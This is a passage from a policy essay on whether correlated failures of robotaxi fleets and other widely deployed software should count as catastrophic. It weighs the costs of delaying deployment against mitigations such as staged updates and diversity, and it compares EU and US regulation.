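None of these events was catastrophic in the general sense of very large-scale harm. Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon and prominent supporter of driverless cars, writes in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* that no Waymo car crashed in the blackout and nobody was injured. He adds that about 115 Americans die on an average day in crashes involving human drivers, and that those deaths rarely make the news.

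His account leaves out the delayed ambulance. A delay of 40 minutes would probably kill someone whose heart had stopped, though the published accounts do not report what happened to the patient. Still, Slotkin is right that people notice a hundred stalled cars more readily than a hundred separate deaths. Human drivers can also fail together. An icy morning can cause hundreds of crashes in one region, and the dark traffic signals in San Francisco would have jammed the streets even without robotaxis.

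Even a dangerous fault shared by every car in a fleet does limited harm if the fleet is small and the company notices quickly. Suppose an update made Waymo's cars ten times as deadly as human drivers, killing about 11 people per 100 million miles. The fleet drove about two million miles a week in late 2025, according to NHTSA, so it would kill roughly one person a month. That would be a terrible failure, but the company could withdraw the update from every car within days, whereas nobody can correct a bad habit among human drivers that quickly.

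Supporters of rapid deployment also stress the harm done by delay. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves (2017), in RAND's *The Enemy of Good*, simulated hundreds of possible futures for American roads. They compared allowing driverless cars as soon as they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Waiting did not reduce deaths in any of these futures, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths over several decades. One reason is that the cars improve with experience, so waiting also delays that improvement.

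A rough calculation shows how deadly fleet-wide failures would have to be to justify delaying robotaxis. About 42,000 Americans die on the roads each year, or 115 a day. If robotaxis could take over a tenth of the driving at half the human death rate, each year of delay would lead to about 2,100 more deaths. Delay would save lives overall only if fleet-wide failures killed more than 2,100 people a year on average. The halved death rate is an assumption, because Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to establish its actual rate.

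The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a broader version of this case in *Searching for Safety* (1988), arguing that societies become safer mainly by trying things and correcting mistakes, since nobody can anticipate every danger. The argument for caution starts from the premise that engineers cannot list the failures in advance. If Wildavsky is right, that premise also counts against caution, because engineers cannot find out what the failures are while the system is kept out of use.

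### What each side has to show

Supporters of the highest severity class need to show how a shared fault could credibly cause many deaths. A city-wide fleet that delayed several ambulances could plausibly cause a few deaths, which is enough to count as catastrophic in aviation. To meet the ordinary meaning of "catastrophic", supporters would have to describe something much worse, such as thousands of cars stalled on the only roads out of a town threatened by wildfire. No fleet has caused anything like that, but there have been too few robotaxis, for too short a time, for this to be very reassuring.

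Under aviation's grading scheme, analysts judge a failure by its effect on a single aircraft, so the scheme does not settle whether a fleet-wide failure should be treated as catastrophic. On that scale, a car that stops in its lane might count as minor or major, no matter how many others stop with it. To account for a fleet-wide stop, an assessor has to grade its effect on the city.

Opponents of treating these failures as catastrophic have to show a limit to the harm that could occur in a single day. Slotkin's and RAND's figures are averages, and in the example of 3,000 cars the average was the same whether the cars failed separately or together. RAND's model uses death rates per mile, so a rare event that hits a whole fleet could appear in it only as a small increase in the average.

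Opponents also have to show that a shared fault will make cars stop rather than do something worse. Waymo's August 2025 release led cars across its fleet to drive past stopped school buses, so a shared fault does not always make cars more cautious. New situations also keep arising as the service expands, and according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), the cars still meet some that they have no script to handle.

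Small fleets currently limit the harm, but that limit will also disappear if the technology succeeds. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year. If a single company's software drove half of them, an update that made its cars ten times as deadly as human drivers would kill about 3,400 people a week, compared with about 340 for human drivers. Even if the company withdrew the update after two days, it would have caused almost 900 extra deaths, which is catastrophic by any definition.

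It therefore makes sense to base the severity class on how much a place depends on one system. A few hundred robotaxis in a city with buses, taxis and private cars do not yet generally justify the highest class. The case for that class is much stronger when one company carries a large share of a city's passengers, or one program helps run most of its hospitals.

Dependence on autonomous vehicles can also make cautious decisions harmful. In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service before forecast storms, and the mayor welcomed the decision, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). The pause was sensible in a city where most people can travel another way. If many residents had given up their cars, the same pause could strand them when they needed to leave. Smith and Wansley included mass dependence on automated vehicles among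 the conditions that emergency planners should prepare for.

### What the highest class would require

If the FAA's rule against catastrophic single failures were applied to a fleet, no single software fault, lost connection or power cut could be allowed to stop or misdirect all the vehicles at once. Engineers could work towards that without listing every possible fault, just as an interlock on the Therac-25 would have protected patients from errors nobody had found.

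Diversity is the most direct way to keep one fault from stopping every car at once. A company could run two independently developed driving programs, each in half of its cars. This would be expensive, and Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that separately written programs often fail on the same inputs. Using two programs also would not help if both halves of the fleet relied on the same remote assistants. A city can get some diversity more cheaply by licensing several companies, as long as they do not all depend on the same mobile network or cloud provider.

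Staged updates limit how many units receive a fault before anyone notices it. The CrowdStrike fault crashed computers almost immediately, so releasing the update to 1% of them first would have exposed it while affecting about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million. The company has since introduced staged releases for this kind of update.

Staging works much worse when a fault needs a rare trigger. Suppose a company tries a new version in 30 of its 3,000 cars for a week, which gives 210 car-days. If the fault affects each car on one day in 100, the trial has about an 88% chance of revealing it. If the fault appears only in a large blackout, the trial will almost certainly miss it. Waymo's gradual rollout of its school-bus release did not expose the fault before the release had reached most of the fleet. Staging also delays fixes for known faults, so a company needs a faster way to release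 urgent ones.

A manual fallback has to work when everyone needs it at once. For robotaxis, this means enough remote assistants for the worst day, a hotline that people answer and a quick way for firefighters to move a car. For hospitals, it means regular practice with paper records.

Cars should also depend less on outside help. The engineering standard that defines levels of automation lets a car end a trip by reaching a "minimal risk condition", but Smith argues that it sets no minimum requirements for what counts as one. He suggests that a car that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3, which still requires a person to be ready to take over. Companies describe their robotaxis as level 4, meaning the car can handle its own failures within its operating conditions. According to the Ifeng commentary, a draft Chinese national standard from June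 2026 would require the onboard system to respond sensibly by itself when communication or remote assistance fails.

The last requirement is independent investigation, triggered by the number of units that failed as well as by injuries. SFCTA reported that at the city's hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many vehicles it had for each remote operator. According to The Voice of San Francisco, a judge also reprimanded Waymo for trying to keep the number of stoppages secret. The most detailed public explanation of the fault behind the CrowdStrike outage comes from CrowdStrike itself. The United States had a Cyber Safety Review Board that could examine such events, but the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025.

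These measures would cost money and slow some releases, but they are much less drastic than keeping driverless cars off the road until they are nearly perfect. The RAND argument is a strong objection to long bans, but a weaker one to a requirement to hire more remote assistants or spread an update over two weeks.

### How European and American law classify these systems

The EU's AI Act labels whole systems "high-risk" according to their use, rather than grading failures by severity. Makers of these systems must manage risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight and make the systems robust. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed most of these duties, which were due to start that August. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates.

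| Area | When the AI Act treats a system as high-risk | High-risk duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure | It is a safety component in managing road traffic, digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices | It is a device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess | 2 August 2028 |
| Cars and aircraft | It is a safety component that an outside body must assess | No direct date, because the duties come through vehicle and aviation law |

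White & Case gives aviation equipment as an example of products with the August 2028 date, but Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* ties that date to section A of the Act's list of product laws. Cuatrecasas's reading is more precise because aviation and vehicle laws are in section B.

Failures that have similar effects in an emergency can fall under different laws. An AI program that controls traffic lights can count as high-risk infrastructure, while a fleet of robotaxis that blocks the same junction falls under vehicle law. The EU's 2022 rules for approving automated driving systems include a suggested limit of one death in 10 million hours of operation. Because this limit is an average, a fleet could meet it even if all its failures happened on the same day.

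The Act also excludes components used solely for cybersecurity from its definition of infrastructure safety components, so a program like CrowdStrike's would not count as one even if it used AI. The Omnibus narrowed the term further. A program that only assists users or improves performance is not automatically a safety component if its failure creates no risk to health or safety. An assessor who looked at one car's request for confirmation might well conclude that a slow answer creates no such risk.

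Under the Act, an infrastructure disruption by itself is a "serious incident" only if it is both serious and irreversible. The San Francisco and Wuhan stoppages were serious but ended within hours or days, so similar events would probably not qualify unless they also badly hurt somebody or caused serious harm to property.

Medical devices remain high-risk, but their position may change again. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), a Commission proposal from December 2025 would regulate them primarily under the existing device rules.

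The United States has no general law like the AI Act. Car makers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA can order recalls and collects crash reports, so a company need not report a fleet-wide stop to it if nobody crashes. The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by their risk to patients. These classes do not cover the security software on a hospital's ordinary computers, although a fault there can disrupt more care than a fault in one device.

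California has gone further than the federal government, with permits for driverless cars and rules on emergencies. Companies must answer emergency services within 30 seconds, a requirement that San Francisco supervisor Bilal Mahmood compared with the waits of around 50 minutes during the blackout. State law also lets first responders direct robotaxis to avoid an emergency scene. San Francisco cannot regulate the companies, even though its firefighters have to move the cars.

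After California barred Waymo from its freeways in November 2026, the company suspended freeway driving in every state, according to the Los Angeles Times. A state agency can therefore affect a national fleet. But California acted only after incidents involving emergency vehicles and construction sites, and its permits do not limit how many cars a single fault may stop.
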